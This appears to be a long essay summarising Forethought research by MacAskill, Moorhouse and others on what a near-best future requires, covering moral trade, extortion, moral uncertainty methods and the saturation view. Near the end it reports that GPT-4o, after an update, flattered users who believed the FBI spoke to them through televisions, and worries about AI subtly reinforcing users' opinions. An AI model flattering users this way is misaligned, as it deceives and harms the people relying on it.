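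Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that abundance leaves many moral questions open, and that a wrong answer to just one of them could lose most of the future's value. One question is whether a good future contains a huge number of fairly happy beings or a smaller number of extremely happy ones. Another is how to treat digital minds. If people own them like software, the result might be enormous injustice. If each digital mind gets a vote, they may soon outvote humans and take control of society, which would be a disaster if something about human values is distinctively important. People could also fill the future with constantly blissful beings who have no friendships, knowledge or freedom, which would be nearly ideal if only conscious experience matters but nearly worthless if those other goods are what count.

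There is often no cautious option. Leaving other solar systems untouched is right according to some environmentalist views, but according to other views it wastes almost everything. A society that chose wrongly might not notice, because its people could be content. History offers some support for this. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished criminals with great cruelty, and often even the victims did not see that this was wrong.

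One error can remove most of a future's value if that value is the product of several factors rather than their sum. If six things matter, each scored from 0 to 1, a society that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 has an average of 0.78 but a product of only 0.02. Moorhouse and MacAskill also try a model with five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future then has a value of about 0.03. Their benchmark for a best feasible future, the 99.99th percentile, is about 0.64, so the average future achieves roughly 5% of what is feasible. Only about 0.6% of futures achieve at least half of what is feasible, compared with about 16% when there are two factors.

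Carl Shulman objected to this when MacAskill and finm (Moorhouse's username) summarised the argument online in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025). He argued that if a great many factors multiply together, people will still get most of them wrong after any reform, so the future will go from a tiny fraction of its potential to a slightly larger one. He concluded that there is far more to gain by preventing catastrophes, such as a permanent dictator who rules by whim, in worlds where things otherwise tend to go right together. MacAskill replied that this is true of 100 factors but perhaps not of five, and that people can also work on the worlds that have got all but one factor right.

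The model's assumption that the factors are independent is at least as doubtful. A society that reasons well about population is likely to reason well about digital minds too. If the five factors were perfectly correlated, the average value of the future would be 0.17 instead of 0.03, even though no single factor would be higher on average. This favours institutions that improve many decisions at once over attempts to settle one moral question in advance.

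#### Views with and without a ceiling on value

Moorhouse and MacAskill's second argument concerns how value grows with resources. On a linear view, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what it could. Filling the rest wouldn't be enough either. If the best uses of matter and energy are many times better than ordinary good ones, as the best experiences seem to be far better than ordinary pleasant ones, people would have to find those uses and devote most of the universe to them to reach a near-best future.

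On a bounded view, value cannot rise above some ceiling. This makes a near-best future easier to reach only if the ceiling applies to the difference that humanity makes and is low enough for us to get near it. If the ceiling applies instead to the universe as a whole, including any alien civilisations, humanity's contribution is a tiny part of the total. A smooth curve is almost straight over such a small range, so the view is linear in practice.

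Even then, much depends on how bad things count on the view. Suppose that goods and bads have separate limits of equal size, and that one solar system of common-sense utopia gets halfway to the limit on goods. If a civilisation spans all 10²² stars within reach and devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to something as bad as that utopia is good, it contains one solar system of bads, which is halfway to the limit on bads. It then cannot achieve more than half of the possible value, however good everything else is.

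If we subtract the bads from the goods before applying the ceiling, the same civilisation scores close to the maximum. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this version makes eutopia easy to reach, but they find it implausible. It implies that millions of galaxies of suffering, balanced exactly by millions of galaxies of happiness, are worth nothing in total, yet adding one happy solar system would make this a near-best future. A commenter, OscarD, suggested avoiding this by multiplying average welfare by a function of population that levels off. MacAskill agreed that this works and said the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed something similar. But he thought the view would probably favour human extinction in the near term, because very bad futures would count for so much more than very good ones.

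The easygoing reply is still stronger than this suggests. Suppose someone is equally confident in three views, on which a common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 of a best feasible future. The average is about 0.53, so by this method removing the obvious evils gets us most of the way to a best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that the method assumes the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. When astronomers learned in about the 1920s that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, anyone using this method would have had to cut the weight they gave to the unbounded view by a similar factor, which seems absurd. The objection is good, but there is no agreed replacement for the method, and Moorhouse and MacAskill call such comparisons "very thorny". They also admit that intuition strongly favours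 a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction.

The claim that eutopia is hard to reach depends a good deal on how much weight we give to views on which scale matters without limit. If it is hard, a society would be very unlikely to get there by accident. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether self-interest might lead a society there, as it made whole countries rich through traders who cared only about their own income. The comparison fails because much of what could be valuable benefits nobody who is able to pursue it. People who never exist can't ask to be created, and designers could make digital servants who never complain.

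### Whether most people would come to aim at it

The second route requires most people with power to work out what is good and act on it. They must also want what is best, whatever it turns out to be. Someone who wants to help the poor, and would still want exactly that after learning of something better, is doing good but isn't aiming at the good in this sense. Forethought reports that a surprising number of early-draft readers thought convergence on what is good was likely under good conditions, even if a single dictator ruled the world.

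People today widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, so we can't infer much about people's final aims from this agreement. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied desires matter will both want hospitals. Once technology can reshape minds, the first may want to create beings in undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, and the second will see little value in them. Forethought compares moral reflection to two people walking from the same place in slightly different directions. They will still be close together after 10 metres, but far apart after 100 miles.

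Some of the agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the United States government pushed it hard to stop. Its president then announced a revelation against the practice in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

The decline of slavery and the spread of democracy look like better evidence, since they involved people changing their minds and not just agreeing. But we judge these changes by the values they produced, so we would be expected to approve of them. They also depended heavily on people speaking up for themselves through protests, strikes and political movements. Chickens, which humans kill at a rate of some 200 million a day, cannot do this, and neither will many of the beings whose interests matter most in the future.

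#### Three places where it could fail

People may not reflect at all, or only within limits. AI advisers could give everyone the equivalent of millions of years of careful thought, but politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is mistaken. Many people would regard their ideally reflective self as an alien whose advice they had no reason to take. Explaining the conclusion may not help much either, if following the argument takes abilities the listener lacks. Forethought gives the example of trying to convince a Sumerian priest that online privacy matters.

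People who do reflect may start from bad intuitions, or from different ones. Two people could both arrive at classical utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total happiness, and still disagree about which kinds of mind and experience produce the most happiness. Each would then see the other's ideal future as mostly wasted. They could also disagree about how far to trust their first intuitions and when an argument is strong enough to overturn one.

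People may also accept a conclusion without acting on it. One hopeful argument is that selfish desires are easier to satisfy than moral ones, so very rich people will eventually spend most of their money on others. Billionaires' giving today is discouraging. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. This is only weak evidence about people millions of times richer than we are, but such people could also have selfish desires that never run out, such as a wish to collect galaxies.

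Moral realism would change which of these failures is most likely. If there are objective facts about value, careful thinkers from different starting points are more likely to reach the same beliefs. But there is no reason to expect those facts to be close to what people already want, and most people may find them strange or repellent. Externalists hold that someone can sincerely believe an act is wrong without being motivated to avoid it, in which case everyone might learn the truth and ignore it. Internalists hold that moral belief always brings some motivation, but this gives people a reason to avoid learning things that would make them act against their own interests.

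If there are no such facts, the gap between morality and motivation shrinks, because the right view for each person is the one they would accept after reflection. But then nothing leads different people to the same view. Forethought compares such agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

The argument about realism is the less secure of the two. Nobody knows how strange the moral truth would be, and if internalism is right, people who start reflecting out of curiosity may become motivated to act on the moral truth before they have decided whether they want to be. The argument does establish that finding the truth would not be enough to reach a near-best future.

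Forethought thinks that agreement among humans, but not with aliens or AI systems, is less likely than either agreement among all three or disagreement even among humans. Shared human preferences are too vague to specify a narrow target, and anything strong enough to bring all humans to the same view, such as a decisive argument, would probably work on other minds too.

### Trading when people want different things

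The third route needs only a minority to aim at the good, if that minority can bargain with the rest. Ord's *Moral Trade* introduced the idea of exchanges that leave both sides thinking that the world is better or that they have better met their obligations. For example, if Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can agree to start recycling if Annie stops littering.

The gains from trade can be large when the parties want resources in different places. Suppose one faction cares only about the Milky Way, while another values resources equally wherever they are. Each starts with half of each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, so each gets 50% of what it could have. The second faction gives up its half of the Milky Way in exchange for the first faction's half of everything else. The first now has 100% of what it wants, and the second has all but one of the 20 billion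 galaxies, or 99.999999995%.

The bargain works even for a weak minority. If the faction that wants everything starts with only 1% of each galaxy, it can trade its 1% of the Milky Way for the local faction's share of the distant galaxies. The local faction's share of the Milky Way then rises from 99% to 100%, while the minority's share of all galaxies rises from 1% to almost 100%. The locals have no reason to hold out for more, because the trade gives them everything they care about.

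Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* describes a trade in which environmentalists keep the Earth and utilitarians settle distant galaxies. This works only if the environmentalists don't mind what happens far away. Those who want most of the cosmos to remain a nature reserve would be giving up what they value. If each side is indifferent to something the other cares about, differences in patience and willingness to take risks can also support trades. Some people want benefits soon while others can wait, and some will accept a risky claim on a galaxy that aliens may already occupy.

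Factions might also fight for control instead of trading. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) argues that rivals may both do better in expectation by compromising. In the example above, two equally strong factions that fought over everything would each have a 50% chance of winning, so each could expect 50% at most, compared with nearly 100% from the deal. But each needs to be able to rely on the other to keep the deal. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* warns that courts typically won't enforce contracts over future income, so many bargains made before the wealth arrives would need private enforcement. Superintelligent AI might later make contracts unbreakable and negotiation almost free.

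#### When both sides want everything

Now suppose that both factions value resources linearly and don't care where those resources are. One wants as much pleasure as possible, the other as much wisdom. Each owns half, so each can get 50% of its ideal alone. Swapping galaxies would achieve nothing, so they can both gain only by making something that serves both aims, such as a society of beings who are blissful and wise.

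Putting everything into this hybrid benefits both factions only if each considers it more than half as good as its own ideal. If one faction considers it 80% as good as pure pleasure, and the other considers it 80% as good as pure wisdom, both go from 50 to 80. If each considered it only 40% as good, both would be worse off than without the deal.

A lopsided hybrid can still benefit both sides if the side that likes it more contributes more. Suppose the pleasure faction values the hybrid at 70% of its own ideal, the wisdom faction values it at 40% of its own, and each has 50 units of resources. If the pleasure faction puts in all 50 and the wisdom faction puts in 25, the pleasure faction gets 70% of 75, or 52.5. The wisdom faction gets 40% of 75, or 30, plus the 25 units it kept, for a total of 55. Both do better than the 50 they would each get alone. In general, some deal will benefit both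 whenever the two percentages add up to more than 100.

That condition may be hard to meet. If the best way to produce pleasure is very specific, and so is the best way to produce wisdom, anything in between may be a poor source of both. Views that look similar can be the hardest to combine. Two people who each want the universe to worship a different god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Even a perfect hybrid could at most double what each of two equal factions gets.

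Much therefore depends on how many resources people with the best moral view control before trading starts. Forethought guesses that people with the right kind of altruistic preferences will be about ten times as common among those with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If they are one person in 1,000 overall, they would make up about 1% of that group. If no good hybrid exists, the future would then achieve only about 1% of its potential by that view's standards.

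### Paying for what everyone values a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a way round this limit. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, but that none wants enough to pay for alone. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with copies of themselves, which the owner values at 1 and nobody else values, or with happy civilisations, which everyone values at 0.001 per galaxy.

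Without an agreement, each person makes copies and gets 1. If they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each gets a million times 0.001, which is 1,000. Everyone gains without becoming less selfish, because a million small benefits are worth more to each person than one large benefit.

But each of them would like the others to make the sacrifice. Someone who goes on making copies while everyone else keeps the agreement gets 1 from the copies and 999.999 from the other galaxies, which together are slightly more than the 1,000 from taking part. If everyone reasons like this, the agreement collapses.

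Voluntary contracts don't obviously solve the problem. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs will fail if one person refuses. If 90% is enough, each person in a large population can expect their signature to make no difference, so they have little reason to sign. Advanced technology might even let people alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that they wouldn't be asked to pay for it. Forethought therefore favours governments that can tax people to fund goods they have voted for. It also favours widely shared power, because each person gains more from a bargain when more people take part.

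This bears on the weakest point of the convergence route, because weak motivation matters much less if people need to care about the good only slightly. The content of their agreement then matters more, since they might coordinate to punish wrongdoers excessively or to leave huge regions of space empty. They might also prefer to cooperate within a smaller group. For example, a nationalist who values a national project 100 times as much as a universal one gets more from an agreement with a billion compatriots than from one with all 10 billion people on Earth.

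The result also depends on people giving more when their money does more good, and at present they often don't. People who learn that one charity does far more good per pound than another rarely cut their own spending to give more. If people devote a fixed share of their wealth to moral causes however much good the money does, coordination will not increase that share. Forethought also considers a mechanism that needs no contracts. If many distant civilisations reason as we do, our choosing the shared good is evidence that they will choose it too, even though we can never communicate with them. This would motivate people only if they accepted an unusual theory of rational choice and believed that their decisions were correlated with those of strangers.

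### Extortion

Bargaining makes threats possible as well as trade. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not. Alice can commit to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If he gives in, Alice uses those resources for things he thinks worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob is worse off by his own standards than if Alice had never existed, whereas an ordinary trade leaves both parties better off than if they had never met.

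Even a small number of threats carried out could be ruinous, because many moral views give bad things extra weight. Suppose 95% of resources go to good things and 5% to carrying out threats. If goods and bads count equally, the future is worth 95 minus 5, or 90. If bads count four or ten times as much, as MacAskill's draft estimate suggests, it is worth 75 or 45. The lower figure is less than half of the 100 the future would be worth if all resources went to good things.

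Threats do harm even when nobody carries them out. People with good values are probably less willing to make them, so they may lose most of what they own to people who are willing. Forethought doubts that every group would agree to a law against extortion, or that such a law would last, though it admits that it has not studied the subject closely. Researchers have published little on threats, partly because explaining how they work can make them more likely.

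The table shows Forethought's assessment of whether trade would lead to a future with at least half of the possible value, depending on which kind of moral view is correct.

| The correct moral view | If people prevent threats | If some threats are carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling; bads subtracted from goods; bads not weighted heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Low ceiling; bads subtracted from goods; bads weighted heavily | Likely | Unlikely |
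| Low ceiling; goods and bads counted separately | Likely | Unlikely |
| No ceiling; value proportional to resources | Unlikely without good hybrids | Unlikely without good hybrids, more so if bads weigh heavily |

Preventing threats makes the largest difference in the second and third rows, and would be worth large sacrifices to anyone unsure which row is correct. The first three rows also suggest that a society could, as a precaution, satisfy many of the views with a low ceiling while giving up little that other views value, because a low-ceiling view can be almost fully satisfied with a small share of the universe.

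Trade can also fail, for instance, if a few people hold all the power and none of them has good values, or if a majority bans whatever a minority values most. Forethought still considers partial convergence followed by trade the most likely way to reach a very good future. Such arguments raised MacAskill's estimate of Flourishing from under 1%, in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, to about 10%, and closer study then lowered it to between 5% and 10%.

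### Whether anyone can change the odds

A low estimate of this kind could mean that flourishing is a matter of chance that many small decisions will settle, or that it is almost certain to happen or almost certain not to, and we don't know which. In Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), Moorhouse and Carlo Leonardo Attubato compare these possibilities to lobbying a city council. A good campaign could change the result if the members are undecided, but it probably won't if they will all follow a mayor who has already decided, even if an outsider would put the chance of success at 50% in both cases.

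Their model assumes that a given amount of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, whatever the starting odds. Doubling the odds raises a 50% chance to 67%, but a 1% chance only to about 2% and a 99% chance only to 99.5%. For a small effort, the gain is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the true chance of success. If we are unsure of p, the expected gain is proportional to m(1 − m) minus the variance of our estimates (how widely they are spread), where m is their average.

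If we are certain that the chance of flourishing is 10%, the expression gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If we instead think it 90% likely that the true chance is 1%, and 10% likely that it is 91%, the average is still 10%, but the expected gain falls to about 0.017, less than a fifth as much. Moorhouse's estimates are less extreme and reduce the expected gain by about 60%. The chance of survival is also uncertain, but he thinks we know more about it, partly because the world has already come close to nuclear war. After adjusting for uncertainty about both, he finds that work on survival looks about twice as good, relative to work on flourishing, as it did before.

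This correction is small next to the ratio of 36, but that ratio compares complete solutions, and the gap is narrower for a small effort. If we treat MacAskill's 80% and 10% as chances of success, and assume that the same effort shifts the odds of each equally, work on flourishing does 4.5 times as much good as work on survival (0.8 × 0.09 against 0.1 × 0.16). Moorhouse's correction reduces this to a little over two. Work on survival would then do more good if a given effort shifted its odds more than about twice as far, which is quite possible, since MacAskill expects flourishing to be harder to influence. Moorhouse calls a twofold change in either direction "small change" given so much uncertainty, and recommends paying most attention to how promising each particular proposal is.

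## Choosing conditions that different moral views can accept

People need some idea of which futures are good in order to judge whether a proposal would improve the future, and they disagree about that. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty ask what a person should do when they can't settle on one moral view. These philosophers start from how likely the person thinks each view is to be right, then work out which option makes the most sense overall.

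### Three ways to choose under moral uncertainty

The figures in the table are invented for illustration. Someone has a credence of 0.40 in one moral view, 0.35 in a second and 0.25 in a third, and must choose between two fixed end-states and a waystation. We assume for now that a point is worth the same on every view.

| Illustration | View 1 (0.40) | View 2 (0.35) | View 3 (0.25) | Expected score |
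|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-state A | 100 | 10 | 0 | 43.5 |
| End-state B | 30 | 100 | 20 | 52 |
| Waystation | 70 | 70 | 60 | 67.5 |

The simplest method is to follow the view one finds most likely. That is View 1, so the person chooses A, despite a 60% chance that A is worth 10 points or nothing. The result also depends on how the person counts views. Suppose they notice that View 1 has two versions, each with a credence of 0.20, which agree about everything in the table. View 2 is now the most likely, so they switch to B, although they have learned nothing new about A or B.

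MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord illustrate this problem in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) with the case of Tracy, who has a credence of 2% in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 slightly different versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. If she follows the view she finds most likely, she acts as a utilitarian, even when she is 98% sure that this is wrong. She could avoid this problem by choosing whichever act is most likely to be right. But in the table, that method would still have her choose A, which has a 40% chance of being the best option, because it doesn't account for how bad A is on the other two views.

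*Moral Uncertainty* defends a second method, maximising expected choiceworthiness. The person multiplies each option's score on each view by their credence in that view and adds the results. The waystation has the highest total, 0.40 × 70 + 0.35 × 70 + 0.25 × 60 = 67.5, although it is the best option only on View 3. The book illustrates this kind of hedge with Rebecca, who is unsure whether pleasure or self-realisation makes a life go well. She can choose a life of pure pleasure, a life of pure study, or a life with almost as much pleasure as the first and almost as much study as the second. The last is clearly the sensible choice.

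A hedge can also be a bad choice. If the waystation scored 40 on every view, its expected score would be 40, and it would lose to both end-states. To win with the same score on every view, it would need more than 52, which is B's average. That average would exceed MacAskill's 50% threshold even though there is a 65% chance that B is worth no more than 30, so an average alone doesn't show that a proposal suits different views.

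The waystation also cannot reach its high scores just by being moderate. Its score on each view is what it would be worth if that view were correct. If it led to A and B half the time each, whichever view was correct, it would score 65, 55 and 10. Its expected score would then be 47.75, and the person would do better to choose B straight away. It can reach 67.5 only if people there become more likely to discover which view is correct and act on it, or strike bargains that serve several views at once.

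The third method is a moral parliament. Bostrom (2009) offered it as a metaphor that he didn't think was exactly correct, and Newberry and Ord (2021) worked it out in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. The person imagines a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, here 40, 35 and 25. The delegates bargain and then vote. Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates bargain as though each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes.

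If all the delegates voted for their favourites, A would have a 40% chance, B 35% and the waystation 25%. The delegates for View 1 could expect 68 points (0.40 × 100 + 0.35 × 30 + 0.25 × 70), those for View 2 56.5, and those for View 3 only 22. All of them do better by agreeing on the waystation, though View 1's delegates gain only 2 points. Newberry and Ord would not hold the lottery, because a very unpopular option might win. The delegates bargain in the belief that it will be held, but the option with the most votes wins.

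Newberry and Ord see it as an advantage of the moral parliament that it can choose compromises that maximising expected score would rule out. Suppose one option scores 100 on one moral view and 10 on another, and a second option scores the reverse. A compromise that scores 50 on both views can never have the highest expected score, whatever credence each view is given, yet many people would feel that neither extreme is acceptable.

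But how far a parliament favours compromise depends on its rules. If the waystation scored 40 everywhere, View 1's delegates could expect 60.5 from the lottery and View 2's could expect 49, so both groups would refuse the deal. If the delegates instead voted on two options at a time by simple majority, the same waystation would beat A by 60 votes to 40 and B by 65 to 35. Majority votes can also produce cycles, in which one option beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. Newberry and Ord admit that finding the best rules may be about as hard as working out ideal government.

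### Comparing what is at stake

The expected scores give a point the same weight on every view. If a point on View 1 counted for more than three times as much as a point on the other views, A would have a higher expected score than the waystation. If a point on View 2 counted for more than about two and a half times as much, B would. But nothing within a moral view fixes the size of its points, because multiplying all of its scores by ten leaves its ranking of every option and every gamble unchanged.

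A careless choice of scale for comparing moral views can let one view dominate the rest. *Moral Uncertainty* discusses an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden, in which a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. Suppose one view values total happiness, the other values average happiness, and a unit of each counts the same. Someone unsure between the two views should then adopt the policy unless they are more than 99.99999999% sure that only the average matters, which seems crazy.

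Comparisons are easier when two views share some values. If two utilitarians disagree only about whether animals count, saving a human life is worth the same on both views, which fixes the scale. When two views have nothing like this in common, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose rescaling the scores so that they have the same variance (a measure of spread) on each view. This gives views equal influence for a given credence. When the table's scores are rescaled over its three options, the waystation still comes first, but it would come second to B if it scored 40 on every view. The drawback of rescaling is that a view on which the choice hardly matters gets as much influence, for a given credence, as one on which a mistake would be a catastrophe.

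Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, suggests that a person should ask how much they would want each option if a given moral view were true. The answers all measure that person's desires, so they share a scale. This would help an individual more than a society, because two people who are equally confident in each view might still care to different degrees and reach different conclusions.

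Whatever the scale, people should keep their credences fixed while they compare options. *Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that, for a class of methods, letting credences shift with context can overturn a preference that every view shares. Suppose a reform scores 60 on one view and 20 on another, while doing nothing scores 50 and 10. The reform is better on both views. But someone who judges the reform only by the second view, and doing nothing only by the first, will compare 20 with 50 and do nothing.

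These methods are for one uncertain person, but a society also contains people who feel quite certain. *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* treats uncertainty and disagreement as closely related facts that two separate groups of philosophers have studied. Someone certain of View 1 has no reason to hedge, and gives up 30 points by accepting the waystation instead of A. They may still accept it if failing to get A would leave them with B, because holding out for A is then worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 57%. If their chance is higher than that, anyone who wants their support has to offer conditions that are good according to View 1.

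### Stretching Rawls's primary goods to whole societies

MacAskill's search for such conditions starts from Rawls's primary goods. Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing their place in it or what they would want from life. They would still want primary goods, which are useful for almost any plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls thought they would choose equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and a guaranteed minimum of all-purpose means such as income and wealth. He later described primary goods more narrowly, as what people need as free citizens and members of society.

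MacAskill changes Rawls's idea of primary goods in two ways when he extends it from people to societies. Rawls was concerned with how people share these goods and wanted everyone to have a minimum, whereas a society can be enormously rich while most of its members own nothing. MacAskill also judges how useful a good is by the members' own aims, although viatopia depends on how good the future will actually be. Wealth can therefore be one of his societal primary goods and still make a viatopia less likely.

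### The five goods

The list begins with material abundance, then scientific knowledge and technological capability. People with suffering-focused views, who think preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, have good reason to worry about these. Suppose a future contains 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and a tenfold increase in wealth multiplies both by ten. If happiness and suffering count equally, the balance rises from 990 to 9,900. If a unit of suffering counts for more than 100 units of happiness, the balance starts below zero and becomes ten times worse. People with such views could still welcome painkillers, or meat grown without animals, while opposing any power to create vast numbers of minds until safeguards against cruelty existed.

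Many religious traditions warn against attachment to riches, but their followers can often still benefit from a rich society, which has more to give away and may leave people more time for prayer. Absolute prohibitions are harder to accommodate. Makins points out that the Ten Commandments do not give remembering the Sabbath a value of 10 or coveting a neighbour's wife a value of −50. A believer who thinks that people must never create artificial minds will not accept them in exchange for abundance, but might support scientific research in general if society can forbid particular uses of it.

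People who value wild nature for its own sake may object to abundance if it brings more mines, roads and cities. But abundance can also free land from farming if farmers learn to grow the same food on less of it. The ability to strip an asteroid does no damage until someone uses it, but people who have it are likely to use it, especially if a rival would otherwise do so first.

All three groups have less to fear from knowledge, except dangerous knowledge such as how to make a deadly virus, than from unrestrained power to act on it. MacAskill combines knowledge and technological capability in one item on his list. If he separated them and added the ability to refrain from using a technology, the list would probably suit a wider range of moral views.

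The third good is the ability to coordinate to avoid war and other contests in which people lose more overall than they gain. Pacifists would approve. Someone who believes in wars of liberation would want to keep the option of fighting a regime that enslaves people. Others fear that governments that can cooperate well enough to avoid war could also cooperate against their own subjects.

The fourth condition is the ability to reap gains from trade. Some moral views rule out certain trades entirely. People who hold that torture is always wrong, for example, will not agree to a little torture in return for cleaner rivers. Egalitarians may also object to who owns what before trading starts. Commenting on MacAskill's essay, Ord noted that economic theory shows that markets, under ideal conditions, reach a state in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. But one person could be doing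 splendidly in such a state while 8 billion are in misery.

Very low catastrophic risk probably has the widest support of the five conditions, though some people would not count human extinction as a loss. They include those who expect the future to contain more suffering than any happiness could justify, and those who think the Earth would be better off without us. Even they have reason to fear a nuclear war or a permanent tyranny. They would find the list easier to accept if it also included specific protections against cruelty on an enormous scale.

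### The five steering conditions

The second list covers conditions that help a society steer itself, and these are harder to keep neutral between moral views. The first is optionality, but nearly everyone wants some options closed. Few people would want to keep slavery available, for example. A society could try to keep open every future that some serious moral view considers excellent, except those that other views consider atrocious. People would then argue about the exceptions, such as a galaxy of digital minds, which some would find splendid and others horrifying.

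The second condition is that people should be able and motivated to reflect on their values. Communities that base morality on revelation or inherited practice may see this as an attack on their way of life. Many of them could accept letting anyone question the tradition, as long as nobody pushes people to do so. The drawback of dropping the motivation is that people may be uninterested in reflecting, as MacAskill told 80,000 Hours.

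The third condition is collective deliberation in which better arguments win, and Wei Dai's objection applies to it. The fourth is decision-making that helps people realise what they value as fully as possible, which fits the view that a good future is one in which people get what they want. Someone who believes in objective goods will object if people value cruel or worthless things, and someone who cares about animals will point out that the creatures most affected by a decision have no part in making it.

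The last condition is enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these structures. People who think their society has never given their moral view a fair hearing will be slow to agree to that. Stability can also conflict with optionality over time.

Requiring unanimity would leave nothing on the lists, because a single determined objector could veto any of the ten items. It is more useful to ask how much credence the objector's view deserves, how many people hold it, and whether a small change in wording would satisfy them. Rewording can resolve some of the conflicts above, such as the one over forbidden technologies, but not the one over whether human extinction would be bad.

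### Wei Dai's objection to better arguments winning

Wei Dai objected to MacAskill that if people disagree about which arguments are better, they also can't agree on whether a way of debating is working. Engineers can settle many arguments by seeing whether a bridge stands, but if a town debates whether insects matter morally and decides they don't, nothing that happens afterwards will show whether the better argument won.

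Dai also doubts that most people have the "hardware" (raw cognitive capacity) or the "software" (a reasonable philosophical tradition) to reflect well. This matters for a whole society because pooling people's judgements can magnify a slight tendency to error as much as a slight tendency to be right. In a simple model, 1,001 people vote independently on a moral question with two possible answers. If each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time, but if each has a 45% chance, the majority will be wrong just as often.

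Dai adds that morality is largely a status game, and that people don't discuss this openly because admitting it would lower their own status. Someone may defend a view because it makes them look kind or clever, and may not realize that this is their reason.

One reply is that people can recognise a corrupt debate without agreeing on which argument is best. A Christian and a utilitarian can both object when someone bribes the judges, bans books or invents statistics. Letting people submit arguments anonymously might also make status less important. These reforms would remove some causes of error, but honest and well-informed people would still disagree because they give different weight to the same intuitions. Dai therefore thinks a solution needs a breakthrough in metaphilosophy.

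A second reply is that a minority with good values could still bring about a very good future through trade, which lowers the standard that public debate has to meet. This only partly answers Dai, because some people must still develop good values, and the rest must understand their own interests well enough to bargain.

The most ambitious reply is that AI could do more to improve people's reasoning than Dai expects. An AI system could check factual claims, show someone where two of their principles conflict, or explain the strongest case for a view they dislike. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that when a user asks about an ethical dilemma, he would rather the AI help them reflect than work out what they most want at that moment. He thinks AI systems should have some broad, uncontroversial aims, but that it would be a mistake for them to tell users that a particular moral theory, such as Kantianism,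 is true.

Such tools would make up for weak hardware more easily than for bad software. Anyone who trains an AI to favour better arguments needs a standard for judging them, and people disagree about that standard. MacAskill also notes that a few people at each of a handful of AI companies currently decide these systems' character.

Flattery makes this more difficult. In the interview, MacAskill recalled that after one update, GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, praised the insight of users who thought the FBI was talking to them through their televisions. Companies can fix such obvious failures, but he fears that systems will keep reinforcing people's political and ethical opinions in ways that are harder to notice. Companionship also attracts users. When OpenAI withdrew the model, he read many of the complaints and concluded that people mostly missed having a friend. A system could presumably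 be friendly and still disagree with its users.

Even an honest adviser could do harm if everyone relied on it. Suppose all 1,001 voters copy a single AI that is right 55% of the time. The majority is then right only 55% of the time instead of 99.9%, because the voters no longer make independent mistakes. Using AI systems from different developers would help only if those systems tended to make different mistakes.

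Dai's objection refutes any claim that people already know how to build a society in which better arguments reliably win. It still allows a more modest condition, in which people remove known sources of corruption and let rival moral traditions continue, so that no single flawed process decides everything. Readers who find Dai convincing should also lower the waystation's scores in the table, and if it scored 50 on every view, it would rank below B.

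### The saturation view and its critics

MacAskill has also developed a moral theory, the saturation view, with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) starts from a problem with the total view, on which the best future is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. With a fixed stock of resources, the best option on that view would be to find the most efficient kind of happy mind and copy it as many times as possible. MacAskill thinks that such a future would be missing something, even if every copy were very happy.

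He compares the possible kinds of experience to spots on a colour wheel. Each happy experience is a tiny light that brightens its own spot and the area around it, and every spot has a maximum brightness, so the trillionth near-copy of an experience adds very little. The value of a world is the total brightness of its happy experiences minus a similar total for its suffering. Because each total has a limit, a tiny chance of an astronomical payoff can't outweigh every certain good. Anyone who gives this view some credence has an extra reason to want a varied waystation, because on this view variety is valuable in itself as well as a hedge against moral error.

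If the badness of suffering also has a maximum, then in a world that already contains enough of one kind of agony, adding more makes almost no difference, and one barely pleasant life could outweigh the addition. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem, and he considers the handling of very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view. Tobias Häberli, commenting on MacAskill's online summary (2026), replied that torture is no less bad for the victim because others have already been through something similar. But if there is no maximum, a tiny chance of a vast amount of suffering can dominate every decision. People with suffering-focused views would probably find that easier to accept than cheap suffering.

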